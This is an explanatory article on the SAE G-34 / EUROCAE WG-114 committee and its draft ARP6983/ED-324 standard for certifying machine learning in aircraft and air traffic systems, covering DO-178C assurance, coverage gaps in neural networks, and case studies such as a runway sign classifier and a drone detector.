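# The SAE G-34 / EUROCAE WG-114 standard for machine learning in aviation

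## How aircraft software is approved, and why a joint committee was formed in 2019

SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 are two names for one joint committee, which has worked since 2019 on rules for approving aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. A machine learning (ML) model is a function whose parameters are fitted to data by an algorithm rather than written by a programmer. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, publishes engineering standards from the United States, and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, publishes aviation standards in Europe. In 2021 the committee published an analysis of the gaps in existing standards. It has since been drafting its own standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, which was still a draft in late 2026.

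The existing standards grew up around software that people write line by line, and most of the committee's difficulties go back to that.

### From hazard to assurance level

Suppose a manufacturer plans a function that guides an aeroplane down to the runway. Safety engineers first work out what would happen if the guidance stopped, or if it were wrong and nobody noticed. They class each failure by the severity of its effects. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has five classes for large aeroplanes, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs them with limits on how often failures may happen. The class also determines the design assurance level (DAL), a letter from A to E that indicates how rigorous the development must be.

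| Level | Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
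| D | Minor | Slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | About 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |

If wrong guidance in cloud could cause the aeroplane to hit the ground, the failure is catastrophic and the function starts at level A. The FAA also rules out any design in which a single failure leads to a catastrophe, so a calculated probability below one in a billion would not be enough on its own.

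Numbers like these suit parts that wear out. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, and every copy contains the same mistake. Safety assessments therefore treat software qualitatively and assign it no failure rate, as Redman, Ward and Carrico explain in *AFE 87* (2020). Testing could not establish such a rate either, because a billion hours of running time is about 114,000 years.

Aircraft software is approved through development assurance, which is confidence, gained from a disciplined and documented process, that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The FAA reasons that engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but in a complex one they cannot determine all the possible states or cannot run all the tests. Level A therefore refers to an amount of development assurance work. Redman and colleagues call it an "implicit underlying assumption" that this work makes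 design errors rare enough to leave out of the safety calculations.

SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the first stage, which considers the whole aircraft. Engineers check that the requirements are right and that the design meets them. They divide the landing function into software and hardware items and give each item its own level. That level depends partly on the architecture, since redundancy or an independent safeguard can limit the harm any one item could cause. Engineers then develop the software items under DO-178C and the electronic hardware items under DO-254.

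### What a software developer has to show

RTCA, an American standards organisation, published DO-178C in December 2011, and EUROCAE issues the equivalent text as ED-12C. It sets out objectives, activities that satisfy them, and the evidence that a developer must keep. The number of objectives rises with the level: 26 at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must also check more of the work.

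Most of the objectives concern how developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also write the tests from the requirements, for both normal and abnormal inputs.

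Only then do they measure structural coverage, that is, how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. Code that no test has reached means that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the program contains something nobody wanted. The measure becomes stricter as the level rises:

- At level C the tests must execute every statement at least once (statement coverage).
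- At level B every decision in the code must also come out both true and false (decision coverage).
- At level A the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the result by itself (modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC).

For example, a rule might arm the landing system if the wheels are down and either of two altimeters gives a valid height. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. In the first test, the wheels are down and only the first altimeter is valid, so the system arms. The second test changes only the wheels, to up, and the system does not arm, which shows that the wheels affect the result. In the third, the wheels are down but neither altimeter is valid, and the system does not arm. Comparing this with the first test shows that the first altimeter affects the result. The fourth test differs from the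 third only in that the second altimeter is valid, and the system arms, which shows that the second altimeter also affects the result.

Requirements-based testing helps show that the program does what its developers intended, and coverage with traceability helps show that it does nothing else. Both conclusions depend on someone being able to read the code and say what each part is for.

Aviation has already had to fit unfamiliar programming techniques into this scheme. The previous edition, DO-178B, dated from 1992, and by the time of the revision developers were using methods that it did not adequately address, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012). RTCA and EUROCAE responded with supplements, companion documents that add or change objectives for one technique:

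- DO-331 covers models, such as control diagrams, from which developers derive software. Simulating a model can replace some reviews, if the developer justifies each replacement in detail.
- DO-332 covers object-oriented programming, where the code that runs may depend on the type of an object at that moment.
- DO-333 covers formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software has a stated property.

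A supplement must be used with DO-178C. A developer who uses two of the techniques applies both supplements and states in a plan which objectives apply to which component. A supplement for machine learning was therefore an obvious option, and whether it would have been enough became one of the committee's main disputes.

### How a voluntary document gains force

None of these documents is law. The regulations set out what an aircraft must achieve, and a manufacturer has to show that the aircraft achieves it by a method the regulator accepts, called a means of compliance. Regulators create a means of compliance by recognising an industry document. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C and its supplements as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". A company that chooses this means must follow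 the circular in all applicable respects.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets matching terms in its counterpart to the circular, *AMC 20-115D* (2017). An alternative to the recognised document must give an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA approves alternatives product by product. A company with its own method has to justify it each time, so the recognised document has much of the force of a rule.

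The FAA has a similar circular for hardware, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). Recognition can also trail publication by years. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) is still active and refers to ARP4754A, which SAE replaced with a newer edition in December 2023. Anything G-34 and WG-114 publish will also need separate recognition from regulators.

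### Software that comes from data

The committee set out to address offline supervised learning first. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) defines supervised learning by its data, a set of pairs (*x*, *u*) in which *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *u* is the correct answer, such as "runway". The algorithm searches for parameters θ that bring a function *h*_θ as close as possible to the unknown function linking inputs to correct answers. The learning is offline if it ends before the system enters service and the model does not change afterwards.

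A neural network is the best-known model of this kind. It consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The results of each layer are the inputs to the next, and the results of the last layer are the output.

The network's arithmetic is ordinary code, and a developer could show that it meets DO-178C. But the network's output for a given photograph depends on weights that no person chose. Delseny and colleagues distinguish ML components, whose behaviour is determined by data, from classical components, which follow instructions.

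### The committee and its members

SAE International (2019) announced its G-34 committee on 19 June 2019, to coincide with the Paris Airshow. EUROCAE created WG-114 the same day with the notice *New working group* (2019). The two groups worked jointly and first met at the end of August.

According to *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), the joint committee's remit covers aircraft and drones, as well as ground systems for air traffic management, including traffic management for drones. This makes a common standard harder to write, because ground systems come under different regulations and software standards, and the text has to fit several assurance scales at once.

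By February 2021 the committee had more than 500 engineers and scientists from airlines, research, and makers of airframes, engines, components and drones. Participating regulators included the FAA, EASA, Transport Canada and Brazil's ANAC. NASA, the US Department of Defense and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, also took part. Regulators' staff can therefore raise objections while the text is still being drafted, but their agencies are not obliged to recognise the finished standard. Large manufacturers have supplied much of the leadership. Gabreau, of Airbus, and Pesquet-Popescu, of Thales, co-chaired WG-114 in 2021, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists chairs from the same two companies since then.

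EUROCAE justifies the work partly by saying that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for the models the committee took up first. Their weights are frozen, so they perform the same calculation every time, but it is uncertain whether that calculation gives the right answer for an input that nobody tried.

The first plans were optimistic. Under the founding notice, a statement of concerns about existing standards was due within six months, but SAE did not issue it until April 2021. In February 2021, Gabreau and colleagues still showed a schedule with a standard for offline learning in 2022 and a second issue, for other kinds of AI, in 2024.

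### Two early studies

While the committee was forming, two smaller groups were examining the same problem, and both included regulators.

One was a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body at Texas A&M University. Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab, Thales, NASA and the FAA took part, and AVSI published the results in 2020 as the AFE 87 report. The team reviewed more than 150 papers and found plenty on machine learning but little on how to assure its safety. It also drew up a development process and concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to models that stop learning before they enter service. Operators could still collect data in flight, but the developer would retrain the model on the ground and certify it again.

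The project's last task was to examine whether a conventional monitor could guard against unsafe behaviour by an unproven model. The monitor watches for such behaviour and switches to a simpler backup, and developers can build both to existing standards. Redman and colleagues thought that this could preserve safety if the monitor detects the behaviour in time. They acknowledged that although a monitor can check that an aircraft keeps its distance from other objects, it cannot readily check, during a flight, a requirement such as "correctly classifies images 93% of the time". They also noted that some of the functions that make machine learning attractive have no conventional backup.

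They judged the existing standards "necessary but insufficient". Engineers can read a network's weights but cannot trace them back to requirements, because the weights do not describe what the network is for. A training set cannot replace a specification, because it may not represent every input the system will meet. Mathematical proof offered some hope. A technique called Reluplex had verified safety properties of small collision-avoidance networks, with five inputs and 300 hidden nodes, but at the time it was far from able to verify networks that process images.

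The team recommended that standards bodies write objectives for data curation, training, safety arguments and simulation, and it named G-34 and its European partner as places to do so. It had not tried its process on a real function, and it proposed two worked examples as the next step. Some of its members went on to work on the standard. David Redman of AVSI is now the document editor of WG-114, and Paula Olivio of Embraer became a vice chair of the joint committee.

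The second study was more concrete, using two neural networks as examples. EASA carried it out with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing ML-based flight software and hoped to have it certified. Their first project, from July 2019 to March 2020, examined a network that uses a camera to guide landings. Their second, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined one that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second project and summarises the first.

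The main product of the first project was a W-shaped development process. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and verification up the other. The W adds a second dip in the middle, for learning:

1. The developers derive requirements for the data and build separate sets for training, validation and testing.
2. They choose the candidate models and the measures of success, then train the candidates and use the validation set to pick one.
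3. They evaluate the chosen model on the test set, which has played no part in the choice. Careless reuse of that set would undermine any claim about inputs the model has not met.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again there.
5. They check independently that they used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.

EASA and Daedalean called this adaptation of development assurance to data and training "learning assurance". The second project dealt mainly with the later steps. Cima and colleagues treat it as a fundamental requirement that guarantees obtained in the laboratory still hold on the aircraft, where the hardware is different and developers may have compressed the model to fit it. They also looked at how to detect inputs unlike the training data and what explanations of a network's output could add.

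The two projects showed that a regulator and a developer could describe every step of such a process and apply it to realistic systems. They did not result in an approval, and the report includes a disclaimer against expecting one. The example systems were products of the company that helped write the method. EASA still drew on the work for its own first guidance on machine learning, which it opened for consultation in April 2021, the same month that the joint committee's statement of concerns appeared.

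## The 2021 statement of concerns and the choice between a supplement and a new standard

The committee had to establish how and why the existing standards fell short before it could write a means of compliance for machine learning. This is the stated purpose of EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), a 61-page document that SAE publishes as AIR6988 and EUROCAE as ER-022. According to AIN (2021), it surveys AI techniques, assesses the industry's current standards, collects possible uses in the air and on the ground, and proposes a staged plan for a future standard. Both publishers sell the full text, and most of the public information about its contents comes from their summaries, press reports and papers by committee members.

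The statement of concerns mainly concluded that existing standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would need new means of compliance, as Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. It also outlines what a new standard would require, according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee was therefore already leaning towards its own standard, but there were other ways to fill the gaps.

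### What the existing standards lack

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list each concern in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The concerns apply to the standards for whole aircraft and for safety assessment as well as to DO-178C, DO-254 and the standards for ground systems.

The first problem is with requirements. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as an airport sign, so for a network that reads these signs, the labelled pictures serve as that part of the specification. But if the pictures are the specification, a network that has learned to reproduce wrong labels is correct by definition. Developers therefore need separate written requirements to check the data against.

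Traceability is the next problem, because a network's weights do not describe what the network is for, as Redman and colleagues had noted. In a network whose nodes turn negative sums into zero, a developer could double every weight leading into a node, halve every weight leading out of it, and get exactly the same outputs. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) concludes that developers have to map the training data to the requirements in order to trace a learned parameter to a requirement. They can do that, but it shows only that each requirement has training images, and the network may still have learned something else from them.

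The training data must also be sufficient, which means complete, correct and representative of what the system will encounter. Even a million pictures taken in fair weather would be insufficient for a system that must also operate in snow.

Engineers want explainability so they can find out why a network made a mistake, and pilots want it so they can judge whether to believe a warning. In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* (2020), Mark Roboff, then chairman of G-34, called explainability the central issue and described the inner workings of a neural network as "an undecipherable mystery".

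The network also has to work with conventional systems. Its developers describe its performance in statistics, such as reading 99% of signs correctly, but an automatic braking function that uses the result needs a yes or no answer about whether there is a sign ahead. Safety engineers have to decide what to assume about the other 1%. They cannot treat those errors as random, because the same picture may produce the same error every time.

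### How one test can give full coverage

The remaining concern is unintended behaviour. DO-178C addresses it partly through structural coverage, which identifies code that no test has reached. This method fails for neural networks, as even a very small one shows.

The network takes two numbers and computes the distance between them, |x₁ − x₂|. It has two hidden nodes:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

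The output is h₁ + h₂. When the numbers differ, one node holds the distance and the other is zero.

A programmer would implement this as a loop that computes each node's sum. If the sum is positive, the program multiplies it by the node's output weight, which is 1 for both nodes, and adds the result to a total. That check is the loop's only branch. For the input (2, 1), the first node's sum is 1, so the program takes the branch. The second node's sum is −1, so it does not. The total is 1, which is correct. This one test executes every statement and produces both outcomes of the branch. Because the branch depends on a single condition, the test even satisfies MC/DC, the measure for level A.

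Now suppose that training had left a weight of 5 on h₂ instead of 1:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output with weight 1 | Output with weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The test with (2, 1) still passes and coverage is still complete, but the network gives 5 for (1, 2). If a programmer had written the function as an if-statement, with x₁ − x₂ in one branch and x₂ − x₁ in the other, the same test would not have executed the second branch, and the coverage report would have shown that a test was missing.

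Anyone testing this function would think to try the numbers in both orders. Nobody can list all the cases for camera images, so a warning about missing tests would be much more valuable there. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about real networks, where a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

Researchers have proposed measures that count active nodes instead of lines of code. Such a measure would catch this error, because h₂ stays at zero throughout the test. But *n* nodes can be on or off in as many as 2ⁿ combinations, and a set of tests that activates each node once may cover very few of them.

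### Whether a frozen network is deterministic

Freezing a model's weights removes most of the randomness that EUROCAE's phrase "fundamentally non-deterministic" suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs of machine learning systems are "neither random nor unpredictable". The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, says a frozen model may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, if it runs on suitable hardware.

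The hardware matters because computers round results, so the order of additions can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. A processor that adds numbers in parallel may not use the same order every time unless developers fix the order. EUROCAE's description fits training better, since training usually starts from random weights. It also fits systems that keep learning in service.

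In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry panellist named Ford argues for designing systems trained offline within existing certification boundaries, partly on the grounds that they are deterministic once deployed. Determinism makes tests repeatable, as any of the existing standards would require, but it doesn't make them sufficient, since the network with the wrong weight is also deterministic and gives 5 for (1, 2) every time.

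### A supplement to DO-178C

One way to fill the gaps is to write a machine learning supplement, which would leave DO-178C in place and change only the objectives that a network cannot meet.

The argument for a supplement rests on three premises. The first is that a trained network ends up as ordinary code, so much of DO-178C applies as it stands. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) support this in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, where they found that developers of machine learning can meet the objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance at any level. The second is that the parts of DO-178C that don't fit machine learning are few enough to isolate, mainly traceability, structural coverage and the checking of low-level requirements. The third is that experts can write workable replacements for these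 parts, much as DO-331 allows simulation to replace some reviews.

A machine learning supplement could also follow a familiar route to recognition. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026) lists a supplement in preparation, DO-395, on off-the-shelf and open-source software, alongside a planned revision of the FAA's software circular.

The best objection to a supplement is that the misfits can't be isolated within software development. Many of the errors enter earlier, when people collect and label data and train the model, so the network already contains them when programmers receive it. A supplement to DO-178C would also not cover a developer who builds the network into a chip under DO-254. If a network is split between a processor and a chip, neither the software team nor the hardware team can check alone that the whole still behaves like the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues hold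 that engineers can assess this only after integration.

The replacements are uncertain too. Dmitriev and colleagues looked at whether DO-331 already offers some, since the models it covers resemble a network. They found that testing the network can satisfy most of the objectives for verifying low-level requirements but does not solve the traceability and coverage problems. They described many of the new methods for those problems as in their infancy. A new standard would need the same methods, so their immaturity counts against a supplement less than it seems to.

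The joint committee also could not issue a supplement alone, because DO-178C belongs partly to RTCA. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026) for March 2026 records a staff member saying that RTCA has no formal coordination relationship with SAE. The two organisations had met a few months earlier and intended to keep their work on AI complementary, according to RTCA's summary of its December 2025 meeting. At the December meeting, RTCA's software committee presented requested changes to its documents on tool qualification, model-based development and supporting information for DO-178C. RTCA has so far done less on machine learning. Members at its AI workshops recommended several topic papers, one of them probably on linking high-level and low-level requirements (RTCA, 2026).

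### A new standard between system and item

The committee chose to add a layer between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware items. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this layer with DO-297, which covers integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share computers instead of each having its own. DO-297 deals with integrating the functions and the shared computers, and the software still has to meet DO-178C.

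This answer depends on two premises. The first is that learning is a separate engineering activity, with characteristic errors that the standards for system engineers and programmers don't cover. The second is that once training is over, the developers can describe the model and its data processing precisely enough for software or hardware teams to build them under the existing standards. If both are true, DO-178C and DO-254 can stay unchanged, and one document can cover networks in software, chips and ground systems.

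Roboff gave a more general reason for a fresh start. Aviation trusts pilots because of their training and their performance on a check ride, though no examiner studies the neurons in their brains, and he suggested that certification could treat networks the same way. Representative data would correspond to a good flight school, and demanding simulation to the check ride. The analogy is useful, but it leaves out how much the examiner already knows about people. A pilot who lands well in one light crosswind will almost certainly cope with another, but a network can fail after a small change to its input that a person would hardly notice, so it would need a much longer test.

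The FAA has raised the most serious objection to the new standard, which is that it concentrates on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry the agency has asked for evidence about the model itself, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones, and how large an error to expect in use
- how much statistical confidence the results deserve
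- how far the output moves when the input changes slightly
- how it behaves inside and outside the conditions it was meant for
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

The objection is reasonable because development assurance relies on experience. Decades of experience with aircraft software support the belief that a DO-178C process makes errors rare, and aviation has no comparable record for training neural networks. But measurements cannot replace the process entirely. An expected error calculated from unrepresentative pictures is worthless, and to show that the pictures are representative, developers need some control over how they gather them.

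Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) explains that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is considered infeasible for machine learning. If so, a new layer of objectives under any of these schemes could not by itself qualify a network for a level A function, the most critical kind. Designers would have to limit how much the aircraft depends on the network.

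### Existing standards, with tailoring

New standards take years to write, and Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel wanted a method developers could use immediately. They asked whether a network could meet the current standards if developers organized the work suitably.

In their workflow, training takes place at system level, and the software team receives the frozen network as a design. The written requirements used to develop the network count as the high-level software requirements. The network counts as the low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. This arrangement is based on an example in DO-331.

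This matters because DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage at level D, where a failure has only minor effects, so the two worst problems do not arise at that level. Developers still have to test the program against the written requirements, but they can do this with conventional methods. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a level D network can meet every applicable objective. They had also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, for which DO-178C has special rules. Developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which Dmitriev and colleagues judged impossible for a large network.

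One objection is that this satisfies the standard without closing the gaps. In defence of the approach, DO-178C is equally lenient with handwritten level D software, for the same reason, but leniency is easier to justify when the code's author knew what each line was for. Meeting the objectives also does not guarantee acceptance. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk on the same kind of workflow, acknowledges that there was no recognised means of compliance for machine learning even at low criticality. A company would have to persuade the regulator case by case, as Collins Aerospace later did with the FAA for a level D system that suggests cruising altitudes.

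Level C is harder because it includes objectives that level D omits. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to meet those objectives for a system that uses a camera to read airport signs. An earlier level D version only informed the pilot. The level C version can raise an alarm or brake automatically, for example if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

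They used two networks and a conventional monitor. The networks differ in as many respects as the team could manage:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Core | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

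Different people developed the networks. The monitor compares the type of sign that each network reports and the box that each draws around it. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and marks the output as invalid if this ratio is below 0.32 or if the types differ. Following an established argument for redundant systems, the team assigned each network to level D and the whole system to level C.

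The team also required the images to come from three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego) in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at four times of day and at distances of 10 to 16 metres. A tool linked each image to the requirements it helped meet, so reviewers could see which conditions had few examples. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* calls for this kind of tracing through data.

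The second network achieved an average detection precision of 100% on its test images. The team analysed 23 additional objectives for level C and met 14 of them directly. It covered four more, on testing the executable code, only by testing the network models. For the remaining five, including traceability to high-level requirements and statement coverage, it relied on the two-network architecture. The original gaps therefore remain at level C, and the safety argument depends on redundancy.

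Redundancy works only if the networks seldom make the same mistake. If each network misread one sign in a hundred and their errors were independent, both would misread the same sign about once in ten thousand. But if their errors had a common cause, such as snow on a sign, the joint rate could be close to one in a hundred. The team inferred independence from the differences in design, data and staff, and did not report how often the networks shared an error. It chose the threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than to achieve a given level of safety. The threshold is lenient, since two boxes of equal size pass if they share just under half their area.

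All the images came from simulators, and the study did not include the camera or tests of the final code on aircraft hardware. The team left a third version, for autonomous taxiing at level A or B, for future work. Dmitriev had meanwhile helped write the joint committee's account of how developers should build such systems. The 2023 paper presents the custom workflow as a way to proceed while the industry waits for the new standard.

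## What the draft standard asks a developer to do

The committee's draft, ARP6983 / ED-324, gives guidelines for developing systems that contain machine learning and for building justified confidence in them. The fullest public outline is SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation to the FAA that describes Draft 7. Details may have changed since then. As of October 2026, EUROCAE planned to publish the document at the end of the year, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

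The core of the draft is a machine learning development lifecycle, which Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues presented in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (2022). They compared the committee's list of objectives with seven existing guidelines, and only three covered more than half of the list. The other four are not necessarily poor, since they were measured against the committee's own list.

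### Scope and the ML constituent

Draft 7 covers models trained by offline supervised learning, in crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in ground systems for air traffic. The strictest level it covers for aircraft is level C. Ground software uses two other scales, both with 1 as the strictest level, and the draft covers them up to assurance level (AL) 3 and software assurance level (SWAL) 2. If the hazard assessment requires more rigour than this, the developer cannot use the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. A second issue of the standard is meant to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

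Information security and human factors are also out of scope, although the committee has set up a subgroup for each. One of the concerns from 2021 was how a pilot should judge whether to believe a network's warning, and the draft therefore leaves that mostly to later documents.

The draft's central concept is the ML constituent: one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, which the developer assures as a single entity. Conventional system engineering hands over to the ML lifecycle at its boundary. There are two categories:

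- **A container of items.** For example, a program might prepare camera images for a network that runs on a separate chip. The program and the chip are separate items, and the constituent contains both.
- **Part of an item.** A small network might be one function in a larger program, most of which is conventional code.

### The W-shaped lifecycle

The draft arranges the work in a W made of two Vs, as EASA and Daedalean had done. The first V produces a trained model that meets its requirements, and the second puts that model into the aircraft or ground system. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a compiler and chip design for neural networks, a main purpose of the draft is to reuse DO-178C and DO-254 in the second V.

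| Step | What the developer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture | Defines what the constituent must do, how well and under which conditions | Requirements, operational design domain, logical architecture |
| Data management | Collects, prepares and divides the data | Training, validation and test sets, with checks on their quality |
| Model design | Builds, trains and optimises the model | The trained model and an exact description of it |
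| Validation | Checks that the requirements and architecture are correct and complete | A justification for each of them |
| Verification | Checks that the data, the processing and the model meet the requirements | Review and test results, including results on unseen data |
| Implementation | Builds the model as software or hardware and checks it there | The usual DO-178C or DO-254 records, and a comparison with the trained model |

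The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which the model is meant to work. "Validation" in the table is unrelated to the validation set, which developers use to choose between candidate models.

Under EASA's definition of learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, errors must be found and corrected, and the constituent must perform well on new inputs (generalisation) and handle unusual or slightly disturbed ones (robustness). The draft scales its objectives and required records to the effect a failure would have on safety.

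### A drone detector taken through the steps

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes the development of a ground system that detects drones entering a sensitive area. The development followed part of an interim version of the draft. Despite the word "Certified" in its title, the paper does not report an approval. A radar finds objects up to 5 km away but classifies small ones poorly, so a camera has to confirm what they are. The ML constituent takes the camera's images and returns a box around each drone, along with the drone's class and position.

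Experts began by writing scenarios. In one, a drone half a metre wide approaches from the left at 1 metre per second, 450 metres away, on a clear winter afternoon in a town. From such scenarios, the team derived the system's operational design domain, which covered drones with two or four rotors, between 0.5 and 1 metre in size, from 6 am to 10 pm, in sunshine or light cloud. The team treated distant aeroplanes, which can look like drones, as outliers. Operators could keep these rare by not installing the system near airports.

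A network receives pixels, so the team then translated these conditions into properties of images. For instance, the average brightness had to lie within a set range, and drones had to be equally likely to appear anywhere in the picture. Accuracy had to be at least 90% in the two nearer zones and at least 80% in the farthest, which extends to 800 metres. False alarms and missed drones each had to stay below 20%, and detection could take no more than 50 milliseconds.

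When the team checked the data against the domain, it found that 70% of the objects in the original images were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on these images could have learned to associate drones with that position and missed them at the edges, where intruders first appear. The team surrounded each picture with background images and cut out a window of 640 × 640 pixels at a random position that still contained the drone. It also combined pictures into mosaics with varied brightness and geometry. The final dataset was more than three times the size of the original, with drones spread evenly across the images.

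This corrects the bias in position but does not triple the evidence, because many of the new images show the same drone on the same flight. The team also split the data into training, validation and test sets after making the new images, and describes no step to keep all versions of a photograph in the same set. If versions of one photograph ended up in both the training and test sets, the test would be easier than it should be.

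The team compared two models, the one-stage detector YOLOv3 and the two-stage Faster R-CNN. Their accuracy was similar, but Faster R-CNN was too slow. Shrinking the camera's whole 1920 × 1080 image to fit the network would have blurred distant drones, so for the farthest zone the team cut the image into eight overlapping tiles. For the nearer zones, it used three larger tiles and shrank them.

The team had to balance speed against traceability when implementing the network. C code for an ordinary processor closely resembled the description of the network, so engineers could trace one to the other, but it was too slow. On a graphics processor, successive changes cut the time per tile from 26 to 20 to 15 milliseconds. That version relied on a closed-source Nvidia library, which the team could not trace. The team replaced the library's matrix multiplication with its own code, which was slower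 but fast enough by its own account. It still could not trace what happened inside Nvidia's drivers and hardware.

Belcaid and colleagues report that the graphics-processor versions met the time limit. But eight tiles at 15 milliseconds each take 120 milliseconds if the processor handles them one after another, and the team gained nothing by processing them in batches. The published times therefore do not show how the system meets the 50-millisecond limit for a whole image of the farthest zone. The paper describes the process and gives the required detection rates, but it omits the rates achieved, so a reader cannot judge how well the detector works.

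### Whether the deployed model is still the trained model

The drone team's C code behaved similarly to the trained model. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) addresses how similar it needs to be. The draft places a document called the ML model description between the two Vs. This document gives programmers a complete specification of the network's operations and how they fit together. The deployed model preserves the description's semantics if it meets every requirement that the trained model met.

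Valot and colleagues turn this into an error budget. Let *f*(x) be the correct answer, *f*₁(x) the trained model's answer and *f*₂(x) the deployed model's answer. Then

|*f*₂(x) − *f*(x)| ≤ |*f*₂(x) − *f*₁(x)| + |*f*₁(x) − *f*(x)|

If the trained model's error is below the permitted maximum, rounding and approximation in the deployed version may add error up to the difference. The team derived similar limits for other performance measures and applied the strictest.

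Their main example estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. The strictest measure was R², the share of the variation in weight that the model explains. The trained model scored 0.841 against a requirement of 0.83, so no deployed answer could differ from the trained model's by more than 0.008. The team tried several number formats on 4,288 test samples:

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
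|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |

Bfloat16 also uses 16 bits but devotes fewer of them to precision, so the number of bits alone does not determine how precise a format is. These are the largest differences observed, and an untested input could produce a larger one. Valot and colleagues leave a proof to future work.

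Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend making this comparison after integration. Rounding is also a reason to do so, because two items may each stay within their own tolerance while their combined output differs too much from the trained model's.

A newer study shows that the handover to DO-178C remains unsettled. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) assumed level C and found it unclear how the constituent's requirements should relate to DO-178C's high-level software requirements, so they treated the two as the same. They also required the deployed model to reproduce the trained model's output bit for bit, which removes the need for an error budget but makes implementation harder.

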